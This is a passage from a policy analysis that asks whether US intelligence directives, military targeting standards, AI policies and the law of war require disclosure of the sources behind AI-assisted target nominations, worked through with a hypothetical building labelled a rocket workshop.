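This is a reasonable compromise for a product that people will consult for months, because they can use the delayed sourcing to check the judgement and correct it if necessary. It is little use to someone who has to make an irreversible decision on the first day. However, the clause applies when an agency cannot supply "all appropriate sourcing information" in time, so analysts can still include part of it. A one-sentence warning that the main source is unconfirmed would take very little time to write.

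### Keeping a record of sources

Directive 206 requires the agency that produced an analysis to keep a record of certain sources for at least one year, so that readers can still check a citation if the source has changed or disappeared. The rule covers sources that change, such as web pages, sources that leave no lasting trace, such as phone calls, and sources that an agency does not routinely store, such as chat transcripts.

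Some products, such as National Intelligence Estimates, have a stated period during which their judgements remain valid. The agency must keep the source information for these products for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Legal limits on how long an agency may hold information still apply, and an agency can ask for an exemption if the rule conflicts with its own record-keeping policies.

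Agencies must also keep the fully sourced version of every covered product and submit a copy to a shared library, which preserves a record of what analysts cited at the time. A computer could use the identifiers in Directive 206 to find every product that cites a given report, which would help someone build the warning system that the WMD Commission wanted. But the directive does not require agencies to run that search or to warn readers when a source turns out to be false.

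### Changes since 2015

ODNI has made two technical amendments to Directive 203, neither of which changed the standards for analysis. One strengthened the Analytic Ombuds. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as Clapper signed it, the head of the group responsible for analytic standards also served as ombuds. The ombuds must now be a senior executive who operates independently and holds no other post at ODNI. The amendment is dated 21 January 2022 but cites a memorandum from August of that year, so the printed date is probably wrong.

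The other amendment, undated in ODNI's published copy, requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. Congress had ordered such a policy in December 2022. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* show that this law expires in December 2027.

Congress made further changes in December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the annual training to be a separate course that covers how to report bias or politicisation. An ODNI official must survey intelligence staff about objectivity each year, and five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must run their own surveys for two years. ODNI's annual report to Congress on complaints must now list every product reported to the ombuds. The act also repealed the requirement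 for an annual briefing on ODNI's reviews of analytic products. As a result, Congress will probably learn more about disputed assessments but may learn less about how well ordinary ones describe their sources.

Both directives remained on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page in July 2026, with a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice does not identify which policies might change.

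The most relevant change for software came on 2 December 2024, when ODNI issued a new version of Standard 206-01, which supplements Directive 206 and covers how to cite public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. The 2017 version did not mention artificial intelligence, according to Pangea Research, a website for intelligence practitioners. Federal News Network reported that the new one covers services that use AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, says it explains how to cite AI-generated reports, generative AI and classification models, which sort items into categories.

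This partly fills the gap on methodologies in Directive 203. But the standard covers public and commercial information, so it may not help an analyst who uses a model to interpret intercepts or other secret intelligence. In May 2026, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued that the rules on describing sources and methods still needed to expand. It proposed that analysts also account for the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts they gave it and their reasons for choosing that model.

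## Do the intelligence directives cover target nominations?

Directives 203 and 206 do not mention target nominations. Whether their sourcing rules apply to a nomination depends on who produced it, what kind of product it is, and whether an agency has put that kind of product on a list that ODNI does not publish. The text of Directive 206 does not cover a nomination produced by a military command's staff or software. Directive 203 comes closer to covering such a nomination because the Defense Department has told its commands to follow that directive when they analyse intelligence.

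### Who produced it?

Directive 206 binds the members of the US intelligence community. By law, these include the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The president can add other organisations, as can the Director of National Intelligence jointly with the head of the relevant department.

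The combatant commands, which run American military operations, are not members of the intelligence community. Directive 206 therefore does not cover a nomination that a command's own staff develops, however much intelligence it contains.

The boundary is less clear in practice because many analysts at the commands are DIA employees. In February 2016, the intelligence directorate of Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had about 520 posts for DIA civilians, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017). The better reading is that these analysts' work belongs to the command, although one could argue that DIA employees produce DIA analysis wherever they work. ODNI's definition requires an intelligence agency both to create the product and to review or validate it, but these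 analysts directly support the commander, and the command's own intelligence managers review and approve what they write.

### Is it an analytic product?

ODNI defines a "disseminated analytic product" as an intelligence product that an agency's analytic component creates, that the agency reviews or validates, and that goes to readers outside the agency. Its examples include written studies, databases, graphics and interactive publications, so a marker on a shared map could qualify.

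Having nowhere to put a numbered endnote would also not exclude a marker. Agencies must tell ODNI about new types of product that do not suit the usual citation format, and ODNI can issue a separate standard for them. Use in combat does not exclude a product either. The clause that allows late sourcing mentions military operations, so ODNI evidently expected some covered products to support them.

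Other parts of the text are narrower, requiring a product to convey an assessment and draw predominantly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The claim that Building 14 is a rocket workshop is an assessment, but the building's map coordinates alone probably are not.

The word "predominantly" is harder to apply. Of the five records behind the Building 14 label, the human-source report is an intelligence report and the social media post is public. The image detection and the phone data may be closer to raw sensor data. If the label depends mostly on those two, a lawyer could argue that it does not draw predominantly on reports. An opponent could reply that ODNI's definition of a "source" includes a single data record, and that it would be odd to require less disclosure for data that nobody had yet written up. The reply is closer to the purpose of Directive 206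 but further from its wording.

### Is it on the list?

A product that meets the full definition is a "covered analytic product" only if its type is also on ODNI's central list. Agencies nominate product lines for the list rather than individual documents, so listing "target studies" would cover every such study.

It is unclear how free the agencies are to leave a product off their lists. Directive 206 requires them to designate "applicable types", which could mean every type that fits the description. But ODNI defines covered products as a "subset" of disseminated ones and gives no test for what belongs in it. On that reading, an agency that never lists its targeting products has broken no rule. The agencies had 30 days to submit their first lists in 2015 and must submit new ones every year, so they have had many chances to add products made with newer software, but outsiders cannot tell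 whether any of them did.

### How Directive 203 reaches the commands

The best evidence of how these rules work at a military command comes from a dispute over the war against the Islamic State. In May 2015, an employee of Central Command's intelligence directorate accused its senior officials of making the campaign look more successful than the intelligence warranted. The employee alleged violations of Directives 203, 206 and 208, and a second employee made similar allegations under Directive 203.

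Before judging the allegations, the Inspector General's investigators had to decide which standards applied to Central Command. They concluded that the intelligence directives "do not apply by their terms" to combatant commands but apply in practice, because the Defense Department has adopted them for intelligence that the commands produce.

The investigators cited several ways it had done so. Under the 2013 edition of the military's main intelligence doctrine, Joint Publication 2-0, all-source intelligence "should comply" with Directive 203. Commanders had to follow that doctrine unless they judged that exceptional circumstances required otherwise. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the commands' intelligence centres to use accepted Defense Department and intelligence community standards. Central Command had also written Directive 203 into its handbook, and DIA trained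 its employees in the directive.

The doctrine also tied confidence to the quality of sources. "High" confidence meant well-corroborated information from proven sources, while "low" meant uncorroborated information from good or marginal ones. A command analyst who writes "high confidence" in a target folder is therefore making a claim about the sources, even if the folder does not list them. A software score of 0.9 does not indicate the quality of the sources unless somebody designed it to measure corroboration.

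In testimony to Congress, the DoD Inspector General reported no evidence of falsified intelligence and no systematic or intentional distortion by senior leaders, but described a "troubling and widespread perception" among analysts that intelligence was being distorted. The Inspector General made 29 recommendations, according to Courthouse News. A Joint Task Force of the House of Representatives had been more critical in its interim report, concluding that management changes from mid-2014 had led to products that conflicted with the judgements of many senior career analysts.

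People could misuse a sourcing rule by applying it unevenly. Some witnesses alleged that managers required more sourcing for reports that favoured the Islamic State or reflected badly on Iraqi forces. Target reviewers might similarly accept one source to add a building to a list but require three to remove it. The list would then be biased even though every decision had some sourcing.

The investigation does not settle whether the directives cover target nominations. The investigators mainly examined daily summaries, briefing slides and similar assessments for the commander. They described Directive 206 as relevant, but the sentence they quoted from joint doctrine refers only to Directive 203.

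The Defense Department's standing policy, *Management and Oversight of DoD All-Source Analysis* (2016, last amended in 2020), has the same gap. It expressly applies to combatant commands and requires their all-source analysis to be consistent with Directive 203 "as appropriate to the level and type of analysis being performed", which could allow quick or simple analysis to follow the directive less fully. It defines analytic output to include digital and visual formats, so a map marker could count. But it does not cite Directive 206. The department's instruction on counterintelligence analysis lists both directives among its references. The department may have left Directive 206 out of the general policy on purpose, or it may have thought that Directive 203 already covered sources well enough.

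Analysts may also not know a standard that their command has adopted. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Combatant Command Intelligence Directorate Internal Communications Processes* (2018), which covered five other commands, found that most of the military all-source analysts interviewed had received no training in Directive 203 before they arrived. Managers and review board members said military analysts were often less proficient in the standards than civilians. DIA had only begun to admit military staff to its two-week course that year, and they could take up to 30 per cent of the places. The commands also ran their own courses, and supervisors noticed better work from people who had taken either kind.

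Each command had a board that reviewed 10 to 15 per cent of its finished intelligence products every quarter and sent the results to the analysts, their managers and DIA. These reviews can improve analysts' habits over time, but they cannot stop a strike that a commander approves the same afternoon the target is nominated. Training may have improved since 2018.

### Four cases

Suppose that DIA analysts write a study of an adversary's rocket industry and conclude that Building 14 is a workshop. DIA reviews the study and sends it to Central Command. Directive 203 covers all of the intelligence agencies' analytic products, so the analysts should describe the quality of their sources. Whether they must also add Directive 206's endnotes and descriptors depends on the list. Directive 208 gives them a reason to add these anyway, since it calls for the same sourcing in all analytic products.

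If DIA instead records Building 14 as a workshop in a shared database, the entry expresses the same judgement in fewer words, but its status is less clear. ODNI's definition of a product includes a "database", while its definition of a source includes a "data record". The database could therefore be a covered product, with the Building 14 entry both part of it and a source for other people's work. An analyst who relied on the entry in a covered study would have to cite it and, if its age affected the judgement, mention that nobody had reviewed it for six years. No such duty applies when a fusion program takes in the same entry, even to the person who connects the database to the program.

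In a third case, Central Command's staff put Building 14 in a target folder and send it for vetting. Directive 206 does not apply to the folder. Defense Department policy applies Directive 203 to the intelligence analysis in the folder, but not to the operational argument for destroying the building. When DIA or another agency replies that it concurs or disagrees, it sends its own judgement to an outside reader, so the reply looks like an analytic product under Directive 203, even if the nomination does not. ODNI allows analysts to adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, so an agency might defend replying only "concur". But a commander who received that reply would not learn whether the agency had its own evidence or had looked at the same records as the command.

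In the last case, a program run by the command merges the five records and puts a "rocket workshop" marker on a screen that several organisations share. The command is not an intelligence agency, so Directive 206 does not apply. The Defense Department's policy might make Directive 203 apply, since all-source analysts do the same work of merging several kinds of intelligence. However, the policy covers intelligence "derived from the all-source analytic process", and the command could argue that this means a process carried out by analysts.

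Even if an intelligence agency ran the program, the marker might not meet ODNI's definition. The definition requires an analytic component to create the product, but engineers or a contractor might have built and operated the software. It also requires the agency to review or validate the product, but the marker may appear before anyone has looked at it. The agency might argue that approving the software in advance does not validate each marker, and that a marker is only a lead until an analyst accepts it. That distinction is reasonable if reviewers treat the marker as a lead, but if they treat it as a finding, they are relying on an assessment that the sourcing rules don't cover because nobody checked it.

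### Standard 206-01 and AI tools

Standard 206-01, the 2024 supplement to Directive 206 on citing public and commercial information, defines both categories broadly. According to Pangea Research, public information includes anything people can buy or subscribe to, and commercial information includes data companies supply only to governments. Satellite images from a private company and phone locations from a data broker can both fall under the standard.

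The standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source products, Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network. An analyst who used a commercial image in a secret study would therefore have to follow the standard for that image. MeriTalk notes that the standard covers both "disseminated" and "covered" analytic products. Since the first category is wider, the standard may apply to some products that are not on ODNI's list, although it would be strange for a standard to extend the directive it implements.

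An analyst who uses an AI tool on this material has to cite the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Pangea Research explains that an image-recognition model's output depends on its training data, its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. A generative model's output depends on its version, the prompt and any standing instructions. Readers need these details because the same model can give a different answer with different settings.

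A separate rule applies when the data provider is not the original source. The citation should then identify who created or owns the original data, where it is held and what anyone has changed or added. This would help a reader notice that two commercial feeds had copied the same social media post. Of these rules, this one probably comes closest to requiring a provenance record, which shows the inputs and processing steps behind an output.

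The standard's requirements vary by product. Full open-source assessments need citations and descriptions of source quality, while curated summaries only need to identify their sources. Internal holdings and reference databases need good metadata but no formal citations. If agencies treated targeting databases like reference databases, a reviewer might find an entry's date and origin but no account of how reliable it was.

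For Building 14, the standard would cover the social media post, the phone data if an agency had bought it rather than intercepted it, and the image detection if the picture came from a commercial satellite. It would not cover the human-source report. It is unclear whether it would cover the program that merged all five, because that program used both public and secret inputs. An analyst could carefully document the model that analyzed a commercial photograph, leave out the program that classified the building as a workshop, and still follow the standard.

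### Directive 505

Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, acquire or use, whether its inputs are public or secret. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025. Only some of its rules on risk apply to unmodified public tools that are free to everyone, and it does not cover products that an agency is only testing before buying them.

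Under another exception, an intelligence agency that belongs to a larger department, as DIA does, need not apply Directive 505 to AI that the department provides if the agency does not use the AI for intelligence purposes and the AI does not run on intelligence community networks. The exception would not apply if DIA analysts used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to decide what Building 14 was, because that is an intelligence purpose. It might apply if they used Maven only to match weapons to targets that others had already approved.

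The directive gives recipients one direct right to information. Agencies must tell them, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold this notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. ODNI does not define "substantially", and the operational exception could easily cover a target list in wartime.

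Even a reviewer who received the notice would learn only that AI was involved. Two other provisions deal with the inputs. Agencies must maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs to the maximum extent practicable, though a developer could argue that tracing a complex model's output is not practicable. They must also, "when relevant", design and deploy AI so that their staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. These provisions should make it easier for an agency's own analysts to find the records behind a label, but they don't require the agency to show those records to a reviewer elsewhere.

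Agency staff must also be able to review, challenge and reject AI recommendations "when appropriate", and they remain responsible for decisions that use those recommendations. Staff can reject a label without seeing its sources, but they would have little basis for challenging it.

These duties fall on the intelligence agencies, so they can lapse when an agency passes data to another organization. Suppose an agency's image detector marks Building 14 and the agency attaches an AI notice. Central Command's software then combines the detection with the other four records and produces a new label. Directive 505 does not require the command to include the notice with that label. The reviewer might see "rocket workshop" without learning that one model had analyzed the image and another had combined the result with the other records.

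### Are the AI rules still in force?

Both Standard 206-01 and Directive 505 were probably still in force in mid-2026, although the government was reviewing its policies. The intelligence community published Standard 206-01 in March 2025, after the change of administration (*ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline*, 2025), and it was still on ODNI's live list in April 2026. A copy of the list from July includes both documents, but it is weak evidence because ODNI had archived the page and stopped updating it. The Federation of American Scientists' index from the same month marks some other directives as withdrawn or rescinded, but not these two.

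Directive 505 is the more vulnerable because its risk rules rely on National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), addressed to the Director of National Intelligence among others. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the new memorandum rescinded the earlier one and prioritized adopting AI quickly. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, adds that the new memorandum instructs agency heads to adapt their policies to that aim.

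This does not automatically cancel Directive 505. ODNI issued it under the National Security Act, a 2023 intelligence law and a long-standing executive order, and cited the Biden memorandum only as something the directive would advance. The requirements for impact assessments and a common risk framework refer to that memorandum, so they have lost much of their content. The rules on AI notices and traceability do not refer to it, so they can continue until ODNI changes them, though the new policy gives ODNI a reason to do so.

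### Which nominations are covered?

The answer differs between directives. In this table, "unknown" means that it depends on ODNI's unpublished list.

| Product | Directive 203: describe source quality | Directive 206: cite and describe each source | Directive 505: disclose use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency's written target study | Clearly covered | Unknown | Covered if AI substantially influenced it |
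| Intelligence agency's database entry | Arguable | Unknown | Covered if AI substantially influenced it |
| Command staff's nomination | Outside its terms, but Defense Department policy applies it to the intelligence analysis | Clearly outside | Outside, though agencies must label AI-influenced data they supply |
| Machine-generated entry from an intelligence agency's software | Arguable | Unknown, and it may fail the definition | Covered, with exceptions |
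| Machine-generated entry from a command's software | Arguable, through Defense Department policy | Clearly outside | Outside |

Publishing the list would settle some of the unknowns, but it would not help someone reviewing a nomination from a command's own software. ODNI could not fix that by listing more products, because the command is not one of its agencies. The Defense Department could fix it by adding Directive 206 to its policy on all-source analysis and stating that the policy covers software output.

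## What do military targeting and AI rules require?

The strongest sourcing rule for target nominations comes from the military's targeting standards. Directive 206 does not bind combatant commands by its own terms, but in 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told them to follow it when documenting sources in a target folder. For folders, that instruction fills much of the gap in the Defense Department's policy on all-source analysis. The Pentagon's AI rules add little for a reviewer who needs to know what supports one nomination, because they mostly concern how developers build and test a system.

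### What a target folder must hold

Before agencies vet a candidate target, its folder must cover nine elements. The table applies them to Building 14.

| Element | What the folder would contain |
|---|---|
| Identification | A name and a unique reference number |
| Location | The coordinates of the building's centre |
| Function | A standard code for the kind of facility |
| Description | Its size, layout and distinguishing features |
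| Functional characterisation | What people do there, and whether civilians use it too |
| Significance | Why the adversary's rocket force needs it |
| Critical elements | The parts it cannot work without, such as a machine tool |
| Expectation | How its loss would affect the rocket force, and for how long |
| Sourcing | The records behind the other eight elements |

The command's staff must also note any obvious risk to civilians and any loss of intelligence that an attack would cause. If they have found neither, they can enter "none identified at this time", which doesn't show how thoroughly they looked.

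The sourcing rule requires staff to record serial-numbered reports in the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's central record of installations. They must put anything that does not fit there, such as drone video or tactical reports, in the folder. The stated purpose is to keep "all intelligence used in target development" on record so that the vetting agencies can review it thoroughly.

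The rule depends on what is in the folder and has no exception for folders filled by software. A folder on Building 14 should therefore identify all five records. Citing "five sources" or the name of the fusion program would not be enough, because under Directive 206 analysts are to cite the most original source they can use.

What staff must disclose about the software is less clear. The 2016 standards define source materials as intelligence reports, imagery and finished intelligence products, and a model's score is not obviously any of these. Staff could correctly cite the satellite image of Building 14 without telling the reviewer that the "workshop" label came only from a model with a known error rate.

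The standards also include sample folders. Their source entries have space for a report's serial number, originator and date, but not for the source descriptor that Directive 206 calls for. The entries are placeholders, so the full directive presumably prevails, but busy staff may well copy the sample. A reviewer of Building 14 would then learn that the human-source report was five months old and where to find it, but not whether the source had ever been inside the building.

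### Age and confidence

Each written statement in a folder carries a "date of last information". Despite the name, the standards define this as the date someone wrote or revised the statement. An analyst who rewrites a paragraph today from a six-year-old report would put today's date on it, and a reader would have to check the source entry to learn that the information is six years old.

Under a separate rule, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require each command to set a maximum age for the intelligence behind its listed targets. One command could allow a year and another could allow five. Once a target passes the limit, the command must notify the official who validates targets and take the target off the list. The target should then go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Directive 206 sets no such age limit.

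Software could easily apply this rule too loosely. Suppose the limit is one year. The six-year-old database entry could not keep Building 14 on the list, but the three-day-old image detection might, even if it shows only that the building is still standing. A careful reader would object that recent information has to support the claim about the building's function, but a program that checks only the newest date in the folder would keep the building on the list.

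Analysts also choose a confidence level for each statement. If they don't, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A reviewer then cannot tell whether the analyst weighed the evidence and remained unsure or simply didn't choose a level.

The requirements for coordinates are much stricter. For each aimpoint, the exact spot that a weapon should hit, a certified analyst must record how it was measured and the margin of error at 90 per cent confidence. The analyst must also list the images used, unless sharing them is restricted. If the measurement relied on a standard set of reference images, the set's stock number goes in a separate field so that staff can find every aimpoint that used an obsolete or inaccurate set. This is close to the recall system that the WMD Commission wanted for intelligence reports. The military evidently can trace an output back to a faulty input when it considers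 this important enough, although tracing a coordinate is simpler than tracing a judgement about what a building is for.

### Who checks the evidence

Four intelligence agencies vote on each candidate target by default, and the command can invite others. If the target lies in another command's area, that command votes too.

The option to abstain helps prevent false corroboration, since an agency that has only read someone else's report should not add its vote to the total. The command must not count silence as an abstention. It must record that the agency did not answer and tell the commander or the official responsible for validation.

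Agencies vote by field, but the standards do not separately require anyone to judge how a program combined the records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency can say whether Building 14 looks like a workshop, and the National Security Agency can say whether intercepts support the claim. An all-source agency such as DIA is in a better position to judge how the records were combined.

An invented case in one of the sample folders shows what vetting can catch. Voting in April 2012, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency points out that an "Unidentified Area" on a July 2008 image is a recreation area and should be listed among the risks to civilians. The agency still votes "concur with comment" because the vote concerns what the target is, not what is near it, so a commander who saw only the votes would miss the warning.

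The lawyer and the officer responsible for validation can presumably open the folder, but the instructions for that step do not require anyone to show them the sources. The official record of validation identifies the target, meeting, date, command, officer and the list on which the target was placed, but has no entry for the evidence.

### Targets that skip these steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) updated their targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, to match the 2016 standards. The doctrine treats vetting as optional, so a commander can leave out the outside readers. The command's staff would still have to document the sources, but perhaps nobody outside the command would read them before the strike.

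Military units, personnel and equipment that "clearly perform a military function" need neither vetting nor the stage of target development in which the sourcing rule appears. This exemption makes sense for a tank battalion but less so for a truck that software has labelled a missile launcher, because the truck is exempt only if the label is right, and the label is what most needs checking.

The standards also cover crises, when forces may attack targets without developing or vetting them to the usual standard. Forces should then keep a list of sensitive sites and check targets against it, which helps only if the list is complete and up to date. Commands may also adapt their validation and listing procedures to the pace of operations, provided that authorised officials still make the decisions.

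All of this comes from the 2016 text. The doctrine has changed since then, and later editions may differ on these points. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a company blog post that cites Bloomberg, reports that a revised edition was approved in April 2026 but remains unpublished. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of the same Bloomberg report, describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action and a person supervises. A Pentagon official said that the technology now in use does not select and attack targets by itself.

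If commanders move to supervising with a veto, they may have only seconds to use it, as SoftwareSeni points out. Nobody could read a list of sources in that time. To be useful, disclosure of sources would have to come earlier, when a commander decides which kinds of target the system may act on and how much evidence it needs for each.

### The "traceable" principle

In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates. The department's methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit.

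The principle applies to how the department develops and deploys an AI capability. An engineer could satisfy it with a manual that lists the types of data a fusion program takes in, even if the program never shows which records led it to label Building 14 a workshop. A reviewer could argue that the principle also covers the sources behind a nomination, because someone who approves strikes is surely "relevant" and it is hard to understand the program's output without knowing its inputs. But the narrower reading fits the wording better. The principle gives designers a good reason to make outputs traceable without entitling reviewers to trace them.

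### Does Directive 3000.09 cover software that only recommends?

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the policy to November 2012 and its latest revision to January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles for new weapons programmes, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

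The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank those the operator selects. Software such as the Maven Smart System performs similar tasks, so it could arguably be treated as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The argument is strongest if the software sends approved targets directly to a particular weapon.

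The argument against applying the directive is that a program that only produces a list of targets is not a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* lends some support to this view, arguing that the Pentagon would have to update its definition to treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours more modest changes, but says that people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Under the current wording, software that only recommends targets for later human approval probably falls outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon.

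Even if the directive applied, it would do little for source disclosure. It requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators can understand and that shows them the system's status. An operator could learn that the program was working normally without learning that its main evidence was six years old.

The wording of Directive 3000.09 may soon change. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it.

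### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security in October 2024, together with National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and set out steps for managing the risks of others. Two of the prohibitions related indirectly to sourcing. Agencies could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this, and they could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

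The first of these rules did require agencies to tell a product's readers that AI had produced it, but nothing more. It also applied only to analysis based "solely" on AI, so if an analyst had contributed to the Building 14 nomination, the agency could have argued that no warning was necessary.

Neither rule now appears to be in force. NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum and "associated guidance". EPIC notes that the Biden administration published a framework with the memorandum, and the rescinded guidance almost certainly includes that framework. The White House ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by the same September deadline. That policy should match the rules for civilian government systems as far as appropriate.

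NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines these terms by a system's performance and people's ability to direct and correct it. "Controllability", for instance, includes being able to monitor a system's operation and results. None of the definitions covers the evidence for an individual output. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. It provides for a classified annex, which could contain stricter rules.

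### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum on speeding up the military's use of AI, on 9 January 2026. A press release three days later, quoted by Fudan University, promised to "unleash experimentation" and eliminate bureaucratic barriers. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

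The strategy encourages the military to share data more widely, which could make original records easier for a reviewer to reach, but it does not require anyone to show those records to the reviewer of a nomination. It also creates a way to waive requirements not set by statute. The Joint Chiefs' sourcing rule is one of these, so officials could in principle waive it if they thought it was delaying useful software.

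People carrying out the strategy could still decide to improve source information. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. It notes that Hegseth's memorandum gave that office authority to act on AI for decision support. Such teams could check whether a fusion program keeps the dates and origins of its inputs, but the recommendation would not oblige a command to display that information.

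### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, though it does not mention source summaries. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" here means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

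The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since July 2023, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also calls for feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives. Under the manual, commanders must be diligent but need not do everything possible, and they are judged on their good-faith assessment of the information they had at the time.

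One could argue that this duty gives a reviewer a right to see the sources, because people cannot verify a claim if they do not know what supports it. A commander who knows that the case for Building 14 rests on a six-year-old database entry can send a drone to look again, but has no reason to if the screen shows only "five sources". If the system already stores the five records, opening them takes little effort, so it is hard to call this infeasible. One could also argue that information stored in a command's own system is "available" to its commander, even if the screen does not show it.

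Those who disagree can reply that the law requires verification and leaves each military to decide how to organise it. Commanders have always relied on staff to assess intelligence, and no general could read the reports behind every target in a large war. Some sources are too sensitive to share widely. Staff could also use the time spent reading about old evidence to gather new evidence, and looking at the building again may be a better precaution than having a perfect account of what people believed about it last year.

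Each side can cite a mistake from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav military procurement office. Staff checked the location against databases of protected sites, but those databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so the checks missed the error.

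A committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later reviewed the campaign. It described the duty to do everything feasible as high but not absolute, and said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. But it did not recommend holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the embassy strike, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

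This supports the view that commanders may rely on others' work. But a decision about criminal blame does not determine what precautions a state must take, and the committee's point about an effective system also applies to software. A military that chooses to design its fusion program to discard its inputs makes later checks much harder, and it would be odd if that choice also reduced its legal duty.

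On balance, the law supports a reviewer who asks for the sources when there is doubt and time to check them, but it does not establish a general right to a source list for every nomination. What counts as feasible also changes with technology, so leaving out a nomination's sources will be harder to justify as they become easier to keep and display.

### What each rule requires

Of the rules below, only the target development standards require staff to identify the sources behind a particular target to outside reviewers.

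| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target development standards (2016 text) | Combatant commands, armed services and combat support agencies | Sources behind the target, documented under Directive 206 | Vetting agencies, through the target folder | Before vetting, with exceptions for clearly military targets and crises |
| Joint Publication 3-60 (2018 text) | Commanders and their staffs | Supporting intelligence, if the commander chooses vetting | Vetting agencies | Before validation |
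| "Traceable" principle (2020) | Defense Department | How the AI works, including auditable methods and data sources | "Relevant" personnel | During development and deployment |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Those who develop, approve or use covered weapon systems | Test results and the system's status, but not sources for each target | Approving officials and operators | Before fielding and during use |
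| National security AI framework (2024) | National security agencies, until its apparent rescission in June 2026 | A warning that analysis came solely from AI | Readers of the analysis | On distribution |
| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | Defense Department | No sources for individual nominations | Nobody specified | No time specified |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Military, intelligence and other national security agencies | No sources for individual nominations in the public text | Nobody specified | No time specified |
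| Legal duty to verify | Those who plan or decide on attacks | No particular information, but they must take feasible steps to check the target | Nobody specified | Before an attack |

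## What source information do fielded systems show?

Public accounts of the Maven Smart System describe its data feeds and speed in some detail, but they do not show whether a reviewer can see which sources support a particular target nomination. The Israeli military says its analysts must examine the sources behind a software suggestion, but anonymous officers have described checks that lasted seconds. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) labels some products as machine-generated, but its disclosures about the label do not mention sources.

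The Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards require a target folder to identify its sources. But a reviewer may work from a screen instead of the folder, and the screen's designers largely determine what it shows.

### Four levels of disclosure

Software can give a reviewer four kinds of information about the basis for a nomination. For Building 14, the supposed rocket workshop, they would look like this:

| Level | What the reviewer would see | How it would help |
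|---|---|---|
| 1. A label that AI was used | "Machine-generated" | The reviewer knows to be careful, but not about what |
| 2. A list of inputs | The five records, with their types and dates | The reviewer notices that the database entry is six years old |
| 3. Links to the inputs | The records themselves, one click away | The reviewer opens the image and sees only a roof |
| 4. A judgement of their quality | A note that the database entry may repeat the human source's claim | The reviewer learns that two records may be one piece of evidence |

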